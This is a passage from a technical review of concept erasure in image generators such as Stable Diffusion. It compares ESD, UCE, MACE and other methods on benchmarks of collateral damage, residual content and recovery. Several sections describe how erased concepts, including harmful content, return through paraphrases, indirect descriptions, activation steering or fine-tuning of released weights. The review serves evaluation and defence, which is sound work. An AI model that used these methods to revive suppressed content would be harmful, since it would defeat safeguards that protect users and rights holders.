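By this measure, object erasure is only mildly local, and style erasure is barely local at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a short list of protected neighbours will miss many of the concepts that a style erasure affects. The weak effect of distance may come partly from the score itself, which also counts harmless changes, such as a different wall behind a bicycle.

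George and colleagues compared methods by erasing one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and using a vision-language model to check related and unrelated concepts. Their ten targets included Pikachu, Brad Pitt and "apple". The original model's accuracy was 89%.

| Method | Related concepts still drawn | Unrelated concepts still drawn |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 60% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 55% | 77% |
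| MACE | 69% | 83% |
| UCE | 65% | 39% |

With 12 of the 13 methods tested, erasure harmed related concepts more than unrelated ones, as locality predicts. Unrelated concepts often got worse too, by 14 points with ESD-u. UCE was the exception, harming unrelated concepts more than related ones. After this first erasure, its images also matched the harmless parts of the target prompts less well than any other method's, which suggests that the edit damaged the whole model. This conflicts with the UCE paper's own results for single objects, possibly because the settings differed.

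Erasure also becomes less local when it targets many concepts. Bui and colleagues erased all 25 of their concepts at once and tested 75 others. The average detection rate for those 75 fell from 96.8% to 72.1% with ESD and to 0.1% with UCE. ESD's damage did not simply increase with closeness to the targets. Animals related to the erased dogs, such as the chihuahua and the red fox, stayed at 94%, while furniture dropped from 97% to 65% and instruments such as the piano and the guitar fell to 33%. With so many targets, most concepts are probably close to at least one.

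### One curve, two readings

Saha and colleagues plotted detection rates after erasure against two measures of distance from the target, CLIP similarity and the number of changed attributes, separately for the erase set and the preserve set. In both plots, the rate is low near the target and rises with distance.

Across the preserve set, that rise should come as early as possible, because every concept there is supposed to survive. In practice it came late. CLIP recognised 92% of preserve-set concepts before erasure, but only 67% after UCE, 54% after ESD and 53% after SPM. Across the erase set, the same rise is a failure, because it means that variants of the target are coming back. Whether a locality radius is good therefore depends on which concepts fall inside it. When the target is "car", for example, a short radius protects "bus" but may fail to erase "small red wooden car".

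If an erasure really did act like a sphere of radius $r$ around the target $e$, it could satisfy both requirements only if

$$\max_{c \,\in\, \text{erase set}} d(e,c) \;<\; r \;<\; \min_{c \,\in\, \text{preserve set}} d(e,c)$$

Every variant of the target would have to be closer to it than any neighbour is. The Van Gogh example suggests that this can easily fail in text space, since other painters' names may well be closer to "Van Gogh style" than "starry night" is. In image space, the order may be reversed.

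The affected region need not be a sphere around the erased concept, however. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trains a small extra network that takes each prompt's CLIP embedding and produces a matching change to the weights. The aim is for the network to learn the shape of the affected region, making a large change for "cat" and almost none for "dog".

### EraseBench: look-alikes, pairs and paraphrases

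EraseBench, introduced in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun et al., 2025), tests whether erasing a concept also removes its paraphrases and leaves related concepts intact. It covers over 100 concepts, sorted by their relation to a target. When "cat" is erased, paraphrases such as "kitten" and "tabby" should disappear too, but the model should still draw the look-alikes "tiger", "cheetah", "lynx" and "panther". Other targets belong to familiar pairs, such as sun and moon, lock and key, or needle and thread, and a model that has lost one of a pair should still draw the other.

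Amara and colleagues applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler, which adds small trained "eraser" layers after cross-attention, and AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts designed to revive the target. Methods that needed an anchor used the empty prompt. The researchers wrote more than ten prompts per concept, generated ten images for each and used CLIP to check whether the concept appeared. The table gives the percentage of images in which it did. All ten targets in the look-alike test are animals.

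| Method | Erased animal (lower is better) | Its paraphrases (lower is better) | Look-alikes (higher is better) | Paraphrases of a paired target (lower is better) | The other half of the pair (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 41.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 31.4 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 28.9 | 70.7 |
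| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.6 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 12.6 | 57.5 |

For animal concepts, UCE has the shortest reach. It lowered the score for look-alikes by only about two points, but CLIP still recognised the paraphrases in 68% of images. Receler suppressed the paraphrases far more and lowered the score for look-alikes by about 20 points. But how far an erasure reaches among paraphrases evidently doesn't determine how much it harms look-alikes. ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler all left the look-alikes at 64 to 66%, while their results for paraphrases ranged from 51% down to 20%. Some damage may still be unavoidable, depending on how much the concepts overlap inside the model.

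The pairs show that harm does not depend on appearance alone. A lock doesn't look like a key, but the two often appear in the same caption. When one concept in a pair was erased, ESD and MACE lowered the other's score by about 18 points, nearly as much as they lowered the scores of look-alikes, and Receler lowered it by 31. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs also include cat and dog, and pen and pencil, which look somewhat alike. Still, a distance based only on image features would probably miss part of this damage.

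Neighbouring artists fared worse than neighbouring animals under most methods. Amara and colleagues erased one painter and prompted for others with a similar style, for example Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. CLIP recognised these neighbouring styles in 69% of the original model's images, 61% after UCE, 40% after ESD and 23% after Receler. This need not contradict the nearly even spread of harm that Zhang and colleagues found across styles. EraseBench has no set of distant styles for comparison, so it can show that similar styles are harmed but not how quickly the harm fades with distance.

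UCE's good result for look-alikes depends on the detector. When CLIP was the detector, UCE did far better than AdvUnlearn. Amara and colleagues also had a vision-language model answer questions about the images for four of the targets. For prompts with look-alikes, the score for whether the requested object was present fell from 89% to 80% after UCE and to 83% after AdvUnlearn.

Erasing a concept can lower the image quality of similar concepts even when they remain recognisable. After "cat" was erased, a model trained on human ratings scored images of look-alikes such as tigers for freedom from visible flaws, and the score fell from 88 to between 72 and 75 for UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images from before and after a UCE erasure also preferred the original model's quality. UCE therefore reduces the quality of look-alikes even when their CLIP scores barely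 change.

EraseBench probably understates the damage to concepts that the original models consistently drew poorly, because Amara and colleagues removed all of these before testing. Removing them makes the remaining scores easier to interpret, but it leaves out concepts like the bell cote and the oboe, which Bui and colleagues found to be the most fragile.

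## Where erasure stops: sub-types, combinations and indirect descriptions

A model that no longer responds to "vehicle" may still draw a bicycle when someone asks for one. Such pictures are residual content, meaning images of the target that an erased model still produces under ordinary prompts that describe it differently. Nobody has to attack the model to get them. Four kinds of prompt can produce residual content:

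| Kind of prompt | Erased concept | Example | Contains the erased word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-type | vehicle | a bicycle | No |
| Combination | car | a small red wooden car | Yes |
| Another name | cat | a tabby | No |
| Indirect description | dog | a playful companion with a wagging tail | No |

These categories overlap. EraseBench counts "tabby" as a paraphrase of "cat", but it could equally be called a sub-type. The label matters less than whether the prompt contains the erased word. A combination contains it, so an edit to that word affects the prompt directly. A weight edit affects prompts without the word only to the extent that their text embeddings or image features overlap with the target's.

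### Combinations with attributes

Saha and colleagues built the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark to test combinations and sub-types. Each object has 64 prompts. One is the object's name alone, and the other 63 add one to three attributes: a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 images per model. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP detected each thing.

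| Method | The erased object, across its erase set | A vehicle, after erasing "vehicle" | The erased object's attribute on another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7 | 95.7 | 35.0 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 94.8 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 94.0 | 60.9 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 94.2 | 52.1 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 91.6 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 95.4 | 57.3 |

Between a quarter and a third of the images from an erased object's erase set still show the object. Detectors find it more often when the prompt is further from its bare name. For example, all six methods suppressed "a bird", but the models still drew a red bird when prompted for one. The averages were nearly the same when Saha and colleagues used three question-answering models as alternative detectors, and when they tested four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

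This is probably because "car" has a different embedding in "a small red wooden car" than it has alone, so an edit fitted to one has less effect on the other. RECE and AdvUnlearn, the two methods that search for further inputs to erase, also have the lowest averages.

Averages hide large differences between objects. After erasure with SPM, CLIP still detected teddy bears in 86% of images and cars in 81%, but forks in only 21%. Forks look easy to erase partly because the unedited model produced a recognisable one in just 37% of images. RECE has the best average, but UCE was better at erasing cars, leaving them in 35% of images compared with 68% for RECE.

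### Sub-types of a category

Saha and colleagues also erased the category words themselves, then prompted for members of each category with and without attributes, and used CLIP to classify the images by category. After "vehicle" was erased, CLIP still detected a vehicle in 92 to 95% of images, almost the same share as before. All the methods suppressed "food" as a prompt on its own, but the models still drew a large pizza when prompted for one.

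Detection stayed above 80% with every method in seven of the 11 categories: vehicles, outdoor objects, animals, sports equipment, food, furniture and appliances. The paper gives the count as six in its introduction and eight in its discussion of the results, but its detailed figures show seven.

After erasure, detection fell most for "kitchen", from 95% to between 59% and 66%, and for "indoor", from 86% to between 57% and 62%. Both words describe places rather than types of object. CLIP may no longer classify a cup on a plain background as "kitchen" even though the cup is still there, so the drop may overstate how many cups and forks disappeared.

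UCE's algebra suggests why a category is so much harder to erase than an object. The category's name is a single point in the embedding space, and its members lie around it in many directions. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and "car", "boat" and "bicycle" each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to "vehicle". Without protected concepts, UCE shifts the outputs by

$$s(\text{vehicle}) = \frac{1}{0.1+1} = 0.91, \qquad s(\text{car}) = s(\text{boat}) = s(\text{bicycle}) = \frac{0.5}{0.1+1} = 0.45$$

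The similarity of 0.5 is invented, and real values may well be higher, but even a large shift would not remove a car completely. Every output moves in the direction from "vehicle" to the anchor, which removes some of what the word "vehicle" contributes to an image. The shift doesn't specifically remove features that the word "car" contributes by itself, such as the windscreen and doors, and an image with those features still shows a vehicle.

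A wider erasure around the category's name would not necessarily solve this, because CLIP does not arrange concepts by type. Xue and colleagues measured straight-line distances from "dog" in CLIP's text space and found "cat" at 0.42, "pig" at 0.47, "service dog" at 0.53 and "guide dog" at 0.54. A locality radius large enough to include guide dogs would also include cats and pigs.

### Attributes that move to another object

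When a model is edited to erase an object, the object's attributes can move to other objects in the image. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage and tested it with prompts that name two objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After "bench" was erased, the model drew a wooden bird. CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of the unedited model's images. After erasure, the figure ranged from 52% (UCE) to 61% (SPM) across the six methods.

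After the bench is erased, the word "wooden" remains in the prompt, and attention maps show its influence moving from the bench to the bird. In another example, the methods mostly failed to remove a large couch, and the model also enlarged the donut next to it. An attribute can therefore leak to another object even when the erasure fails.

After erasure, CLIP detected size on the wrong object in 67 to 76% of images, which led Saha and colleagues to conclude that size leaks most, but the figure was already 55% before erasure. Colour leakage rose more consistently, from 20% to between 46% and 50%. Tests of single objects would miss such failures in prompts for two objects, since the erasure rate and the detection rate for birds may both look fine even when the birds are shown as wooden.

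Erasure also changes attention to the erased object's own word. In an unedited model, attention to a word concentrates where its object appears and spreads out when the object is missing. Saha and colleagues found the reverse after erasure, with attention concentrated when the object was gone and scattered over irrelevant parts of the image when it remained. One possible reason is that the model generated the object in those cases mainly through other words and layers, but the attention maps alone can't establish that.

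### Other names for the same thing

SEE leaves out synonyms, which are the main subject of Xue and colleagues' work. They call any expression that refers to the same concept a coreference, whether it is a synonym or a description such as "Disney's iconic mascot" for Mickey Mouse. Their dataset has 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. For each one, a language model listed 15 coreferences to erase and 15 similar concepts to keep.

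Their method, CRCE, adds these lists to ESD's loss. If $\epsilon_{\text{target}}(c)$ is the training target that ESD computes for the concept's main name $c$, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(c') - \epsilon_{\text{target}}(c)\right\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} w_r\left\|\epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon^*(r)\right\|^2$$

The first sum trains the model to treat each coreference $c'$ like the main name. The second keeps the model's predictions for each similar concept $r$ unchanged. The weights $w$ range from 0.2 to 1, depending on how certain the language model was that the phrase belonged on the list. Each training step uses five coreferences and three similar concepts, drawn at random.

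Xue and colleagues trained on ten of the fifteen phrases in each list and held back the other five for testing. The table shows the percentage of images in which a vision-language model recognised each object concept.

| Method | Main name | Coreferences used in training | Coreferences held back | Similar concepts held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83 | 87 | 92 | 81 |
| ESD-x | 3 | 38 | 40 | 70 |
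| UCE | 1 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| CRCE with random points near the target | 27 | 58 | 62 | 85 |
| CRCE | 1 | 13 | 26 | 80 |

CRCE improves on ESD-x for both coreferences and similar concepts, which suggests that some of ESD-x's damage was avoidable. But coreferences held back from CRCE's training were twice as likely to survive erasure as those it trained on. When Xue and colleagues replaced the language model's list with random points from a sphere around the target in CLIP space, 62% of the held-back coreferences survived. This is direct evidence that a sphere in CLIP space poorly matches what people mean by a concept.

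UCE suppressed the coreferences more thoroughly than CRCE, but it also destroyed most of the similar concepts. In SEE, however, UCE preserved more than any other method, so its settings probably differed between the two studies.

The same test is less informative about characters and celebrities, because the unedited model drew the right character for only 30% of the held-back coreferences and the right celebrity for 18%. Low figures after an erasure may therefore reflect coreferences the model never learned.

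### Descriptions that never name the target

A prompt can also describe a concept without naming it, which is less direct than using a synonym. *EMMA* tests this for 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and seven categories of harmful content. For each object, it used ChatGPT to write ten synonyms or nicknames, five one-sentence descriptions and five longer ones, then generated 30 images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images that still showed the object.

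| Prompt | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Synonym or nickname | 59.1 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |

MACE almost completely removed objects when the prompt named them, but three in ten images from long descriptions still showed them. ESD reduced detection of the objects by 89% for prompts that named them, but only by half for long descriptions. UCE was less effective than MACE on names but slightly more effective on descriptions, so ranking the methods on names alone would be misleading.

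These figures depend on a detector that is less accurate on images from erased models. When the researchers labelled samples by hand, they found that the detector had correctly classified 97% of the unedited model's images but only 68% of those from models edited with ESD, UCE and MACE. A gap of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though the gap between names and long descriptions is much larger.

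The descriptions seem clear to people. Four English speakers had to match each of 94 descriptions, drawn from all five domains, to one of five concepts. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, and made no mistakes on objects. The image model was often less accurate. Before any erasure, only 4% of images from short descriptions of celebrities and 8% from long ones showed the right person. Erasure can hardly lower such figures, so *EMMA* provides good evidence of residual content for objects but almost none for celebrities.

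### Harm categories have no single name

"Violence" is a broad concept, closer to "vehicle" than to "car". A battlefield, a bar fight and a bombed street have little in common visually, and a prompt can describe any of them without the word "violence". If erasing "vehicle" leaves bicycles almost untouched, erasing "violence" would probably leave many violent scenes untouched too.

SEE and CRCE can't confirm this, because neither includes harmful content. *EMMA* provides more direct evidence because it covers seven categories of harm, including violence, hate, self-harm and sexual content. The table gives the average percentage of images that detectors flagged.

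| Prompt | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | 52.9 | 19.5 | 37.6 | 18.6 |
| Synonym or related expression | 43.3 | 19.5 | 41.8 | 31.7 |
| Short description | 24.7 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 |
| Long description | 39.4 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 34.5 |

The three methods lowered the share of flagged images by 12 to 26% for long descriptions, and lowered detection by 50 to 66% for long descriptions of objects. UCE had almost no effect on images prompted with synonyms of a harm category. This supports the comparison with "vehicle" and shows why results from the unedited model are also needed. For example, the rate for short descriptions was 21% after MACE, only slightly below the 25% for the unedited model.

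The evidence has gaps. The table averages results across seven quite different categories, so it gives no separate figure for violence. The researchers told ChatGPT to keep its descriptions indirect and safe, which may be why the unedited model's images triggered the detectors less often. The human judges matched only 79% of the short descriptions in this domain to the right category.

Researchers test erasure on nudity more often than on violence, but nudity is an easier case because its visible features can be counted by a detector and vary little between scenes. ESD-u's success with nudity on the I2P prompts therefore gives little reason to expect equal success with violence. SAFREE also performs worse on violent videos than on sexual ones, which suggests a real difference between the two.

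### Training on many contexts

A method can show the model the same name in many settings instead of collecting more names. *Unlearn in Context* adds its version, Diversified Unlearning, to existing methods. For ESD, a language model writes 20 sets of prompts for each target, placing it in everyday contexts, such as the actor Henry Cavill smiling. The method pairs contexts so that training removes the person but leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

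For UCE, the method changes the target's token embeddings instead. It replaces each one with

$$\alpha\,\tau(c_e) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau(c), \qquad \alpha = 0.999$$

where $\tau(c_e)$ is the embedding of the target and $\tau(c)$ that of a related phrase such as "a man". Only a thousandth of the new vector comes from the related phrase.

The researchers erased ten celebrities and had a vision-language model rate from 0 to 100 how closely the images resembled each person. With ESD, the added contexts lowered the score for the erased celebrities from 11.8 to 5.5 and raised the score for 15 other celebrities from 31.7 to 46.2. In a test that trained only cross-attention, the contexts also reduced the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected on I2P from 377 to 212.

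The results for UCE were mixed. The score for erased celebrities fell from 4.5 to 2.8, but the score for the other celebrities also fell, from 31.4 to 24.4. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the score for the others fell to 10.1, while erasure hardly improved. Erasing the game character Mario worked less well with diversification than without it. Across 50 comparisons covering five methods and five kinds of target, the diversified version did better in 37 and worse in seven.

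The celebrity prompts in this test range from a bare name to long scenes with other people, but they all name the person, so they are evidence about combinations. The I2P result is more informative about indirect descriptions.

### Would a longer list solve the problem?

These failures may come from careless specification. If erasing "vehicle" leaves bicycles, the user could add "bicycle" to the list. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) partly supports this explanation, noting that a vague prompt can leave sub-concepts in place or remove unrelated ones. *TILDE* (2026) goes beyond names by having a language model write short scenes in which the target is clearly visible.

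Saha and colleagues tested this reply literally by erasing all 63 combinations for an object. The models still drew couches and teddy bears when all the combinations were erased in a single edit. After the combinations were erased one after another, none of the models drew a teddy bear, although those edited with RECE and MACE still drew something like a couch. Part of this improvement may come from more editing in total. Saha and colleagues report how well sequential erasure removed the target but not how it affected the preserve set. In George and colleagues' tests, damage to related concepts grew over ten successive erasures.

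A list also cannot cover every phrase a user might write. SEE can list every combination because it allows only three sizes, three colours and three materials, but real prompts have no such limit. CRCE failed to erase a quarter of the coreferences it had not trained on. Xue and colleagues found that adding many more phrases to each training step did not help, because the phrases interfered with one another and the erasure generalised less well.

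Erasing many concepts from one model also damages its ability to generate others. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four concepts related to sexual content from one model, then tested whether it could still generate 100 other objects and 100 other celebrities. After ESD-u, a classifier recognised only 8% of these other objects and 0.5% of the other celebrities. After UCE and MACE, it recognised 74% and 79% of the celebrities, but only about half of the objects.

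Erasing many members of a category can also ruin the category itself. As Tu and colleagues removed more celebrities, several methods left the model unable to draw a person. Their method, SuPLoRA, groups the targets under parent concepts such as "person" and "bird". It gives each group one small set of trainable weights and prevents those weights from responding to the main directions of the parent's embedding. This kept 65% of the other objects and 83% of the other celebrities, and took 18 minutes. SuPLoRA is useful for erasing 30 birds while keeping "bird", but not for erasing every bird.

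When harmful content is erased, the neighbouring concept at risk is often one that appears in most of the listed scenes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* that erasing "nudity" can stop a model from generating people. Erasing a long list of violent scenes would presumably carry the same risk, since nearly all of them would contain people.

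## What remains inside a model that no longer shows the concept

When an erased model is asked for a church and draws an empty field, the concept may have been either suppressed or removed. If it was suppressed, the prompt no longer leads to churches, but the model could still draw one if something else steered it there. If it was removed, the model has lost the ability to draw churches. Traces of erased concepts that still appear under ordinary prompts show that many erasures fall short of removal. If no traces appear, the concept could still have been either suppressed or removed.

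*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between removing training data and suppressing outputs. It classes most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, and shows that even removing data does not guarantee that a concept is absent. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. The training set does contain people's holiday photos from Disney World.

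### Steering away or making less likely

Lu and colleagues propose two models of how an erasure might work. Bayes' rule shows where they differ:

$$p(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how likely the model is to generate image $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how strongly it associates that image with the prompt $c$. Erasure can interfere with $p(c \mid x)$ so that the prompt stops guiding the model towards the concept, which Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance. It can also lower $p(x)$ for every image of the concept, which they call destruction-based removal.

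Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's unprompted images shows a church, and the prompt "church" multiplies the odds of a church by 100,000. About 99% of the prompted images then show one. If an erasure reduces the multiplier to 1, the share of prompted images with a church falls to 0.1%. If it instead keeps the multiplier but cuts the unprompted rate to one in a billion, that share falls to 0.01%. A user who prompts either model for a church 100 times will probably see none. But without a prompt, the first model still produces churches as often as it did before the erasure, while the second almost never does.

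ESD's loss trains only the model's response to the target phrase, which is closer to avoiding the concept than destroying it, although ESD's stated goal resembles destruction. UCE edits only cross-attention, so it should also mainly affect guidance. SAFREE leaves the weights alone, so it can only suppress the concept.

Lu and colleagues tested which description fits which method by applying seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artists' styles as targets. Two of these methods should come closer to destruction. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training loss, so the model gets worse at denoising pictures of the target. Task Vector first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

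In one test, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object. STEREO is a method designed to withstand attacks.

| Method | Target, prompted by name | Target, in pictures the original model began | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
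| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

All seven methods have similar results in the first column. In the second, UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD finished between 32% and 43% of the pictures as the target, while the other three almost never did. The methods that resisted this test also did more damage to other concepts. But general damage can't be the whole reason, since a model edited by gradient ascent finished only 1% of the pictures as the target and still drew about half of the other concepts.

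The two groups also differed as erasure progressed. Gradient ascent and Task Vector gradually degraded the concept and shifted it towards a similar one. ESD replaced it more abruptly, with more varied images like those a model generates without a prompt.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods avoid a concept instead of destroying it. They class ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE as avoidance and gradient ascent as destruction, and acknowledge that other methods fit neither group neatly. When the original model carried out ten steps instead of five, the rate for STEREO rose from 3% to 21%. Task Vector models rarely finished a half-made picture as the target concept, but could still fill in a missing part of a picture that showed it. RECE withstands optimised prompts better than UCE but did only slightly better in this test.

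A picture that the original model began already contains some of the target, such as the rough outline of a church, so the test can't measure exactly how much the erased model contributed. Lu and colleagues also trained ESD for 200 updates instead of the published 1,000, at twice the original learning rate, and longer training might have moved ESD closer to destruction. They did not study abstract concepts such as violence.

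### The sparse-autoencoder audit

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for suppressed concepts in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it makes an image. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a long learned list. Because only a few features are active at a time, researchers can examine or change them individually.

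The audit covers six erasure methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure, another method that edits cross-attention. The 13 targets are four objects, four artists' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. For each target, Shi and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model's activations, then used them to compare the original with the erased model.

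They wanted features that responded to the concept before erasure and had stopped doing so afterwards, and ranked them by

$$V = A\,(1-R)$$

$A$ is the average difference in a feature's response between cat and dog prompts in the original model, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. $R$ is the fraction of the average difference that remains after erasure, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Suppose a feature responds 2.0 units more to cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that $A = 4$. If the difference falls to 0.2 after erasure, $R$ is 0.1 and the score is 3.6. If it falls only to 1.8, $R$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.4.

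Shi and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked features at each of three places in the U-Net. From the original model's responses on these 30 features, they built one fixed direction per place and added it to the erased model's activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is its strength. The researchers did not change the weights or the prompt, which still named the concept. For comparison, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features. The table gives the share of test images in which a detector found the concept after the researchers added the selected direction.

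| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Bicycle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nudity | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Seurat's style | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Spider-Man | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Monet's style | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Random directions scored 0.00 for cats with all four methods and no more than 0.06 anywhere in this table. Monet's style also stayed at 0.00 with SPEED and SDErasure.

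Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough suitable images for the test. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the selected direction beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points and passes a statistical test. The concept was recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations. These were 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted material.

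These figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran every audit twice, with different rules for choosing the three places, and the table shows the better result for each audit. On its own, one rule gave 22 recoveries and the other 37. They also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

They then repeated the test for cats erased with UCE, using new scenes and settings fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the selected direction and in none with the random one. That rate, 0.15, is far below the 0.76 in the table and would not have counted as a recovery. However, the new scenes were harder, since even the original model produced a detectable cat in only 21 of the 48. A small trial on the newer generator FLUX.1-schnell was less clear, with 11 detections out of 48 for the selected direction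 and 8 for the random one.

### What a recovered cat proves

The added direction comes from the original model, which can draw cats, and may have brought the missing information with it, so the erased model did not necessarily still store the cat. Shi and colleagues tested an earlier version of the cat direction on an ESD-x model with 40 prompts for dogs. The detector found cats in 29 of the images, compared with 2 when they added nothing and 3 with a random direction. The direction can therefore produce cats when the prompt doesn't ask for them, which means it does more than restore the model's response to the word "cat".

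The direction can't contain a whole picture, though, because it is the same at every location in the image and at every denoising step. It can't specify where the ears or legs should go, so the erased model has to supply the arrangement. The model might use information it retains about cats, or it might assemble something cat-like from what it learned about dogs, tigers and fur. One test would be to add the same direction to a model that was never trained on cats. If that model also produced cats, recovery would be weak evidence about what an erased model has stored. Neither this audit nor the half-finished-picture test includes such a control, and Shi and colleagues leave open how much information about the target remains.

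The way the edits work is another reason to expect suppression. Five of the six methods in the audit change only cross-attention. Unless knowledge of what a cat looks like was stored mainly in the edited matrices, it should still be in the model, and the audit may simply supply the signal that cross-attention no longer sends. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, was harder to reverse for cats and fire hydrants. It also had the lowest rate of the four avoidance methods in the test with half-finished pictures. Both results suggest that ESD-u removes somewhat more of the knowledge, although bicycles came back in every image.

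A failed recovery is even weaker evidence, because it applies only to the direction, place and strength that the researchers tried. Monet scored 0.00 when Shi and colleagues used a few selected features, but his brushwork returned when they used the average difference between all the activations, as did Van Gogh's and Kirchner's. The features that worked for cats were evidently a poor way to capture these styles.

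The detector scores are also uncertain because detectors can respond to texture or fragments. In some images, fur filled the frame without forming a cat, which raised the score from 0 to between 0.1 and 0.2, just below the cut-off of 0.25. For Van Gogh, images of brushstrokes with no still life, some almost uniformly orange, scored up to 0.93 against a cut-off of 0.951. The perfect scores for bicycles are less impressive than they look, because repeated bicycle frames had crowded out the person the prompt asked for.

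Human ratings strengthen the result for cats. Three people rated 20 images per condition from UCE models. At least two of them recognised a cat in 12 of the images made with the selected direction and in 2 of those made with a random one. When the rest of the scene also had to match the prompt, the counts fell to 10 and 1. For this pairing, the erased model could evidently still produce proper cats when given the selected direction. Nobody has made the same check for the other pairings.

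Other studies, including *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* and Li and colleagues' work on erasure after release, have brought back suppressed concepts.

### Hosted services and open weights

Users of a hosted service can normally change only the prompt and a few settings, not the activations or weights, so suppression may be enough if it holds for everything they can submit. If the service also accepts pictures for editing, testing with text alone won't cover them. The company can check each image before delivering it and replace the model when someone finds a gap. An output filter can have gaps too, and as Bogen and colleagues point out, it has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so the service as a whole still contains the concept even if it has been removed from the generator.

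Bogen and colleagues note that hiding an output would probably not meet a legal demand to delete training data. It may be enough where the concern is what people can see. In 2019, for example, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain search results from users in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying information.

What an erasure leaves inside a model matters much more once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then inspect and change the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Li and colleagues found that even adapting a model to an unrelated subject can weaken an erasure, so a user may recover the concept without intending to. They also acknowledge that no current weight-editing method, including their own, can guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept when someone deliberately trains it to.

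The audit requires the unedited model, which anyone can download in the case of Stable Diffusion 1.4. But someone who wants the erased concept can also download that model, and so doesn't need to recover the concept from the edited one. Erasure offers more protection when the developer never releases the unedited version.

Developers of open models can also combine suppression with cleaner training data. According to the model card for *FLUX.2 dev*, an openly released image generator, Black Forest Labs filtered known child sexual abuse material and several kinds of explicit content out of the training data. The company then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. Black Forest Labs (2026) says filtering can also help prevent users from combining lawful features into an unlawful image. CommonCanvas suggests that filtering can't rule out such combinations, because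 a model may learn enough about a concept from the remaining pictures.

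## Whether wider erasure must damage neighbouring concepts

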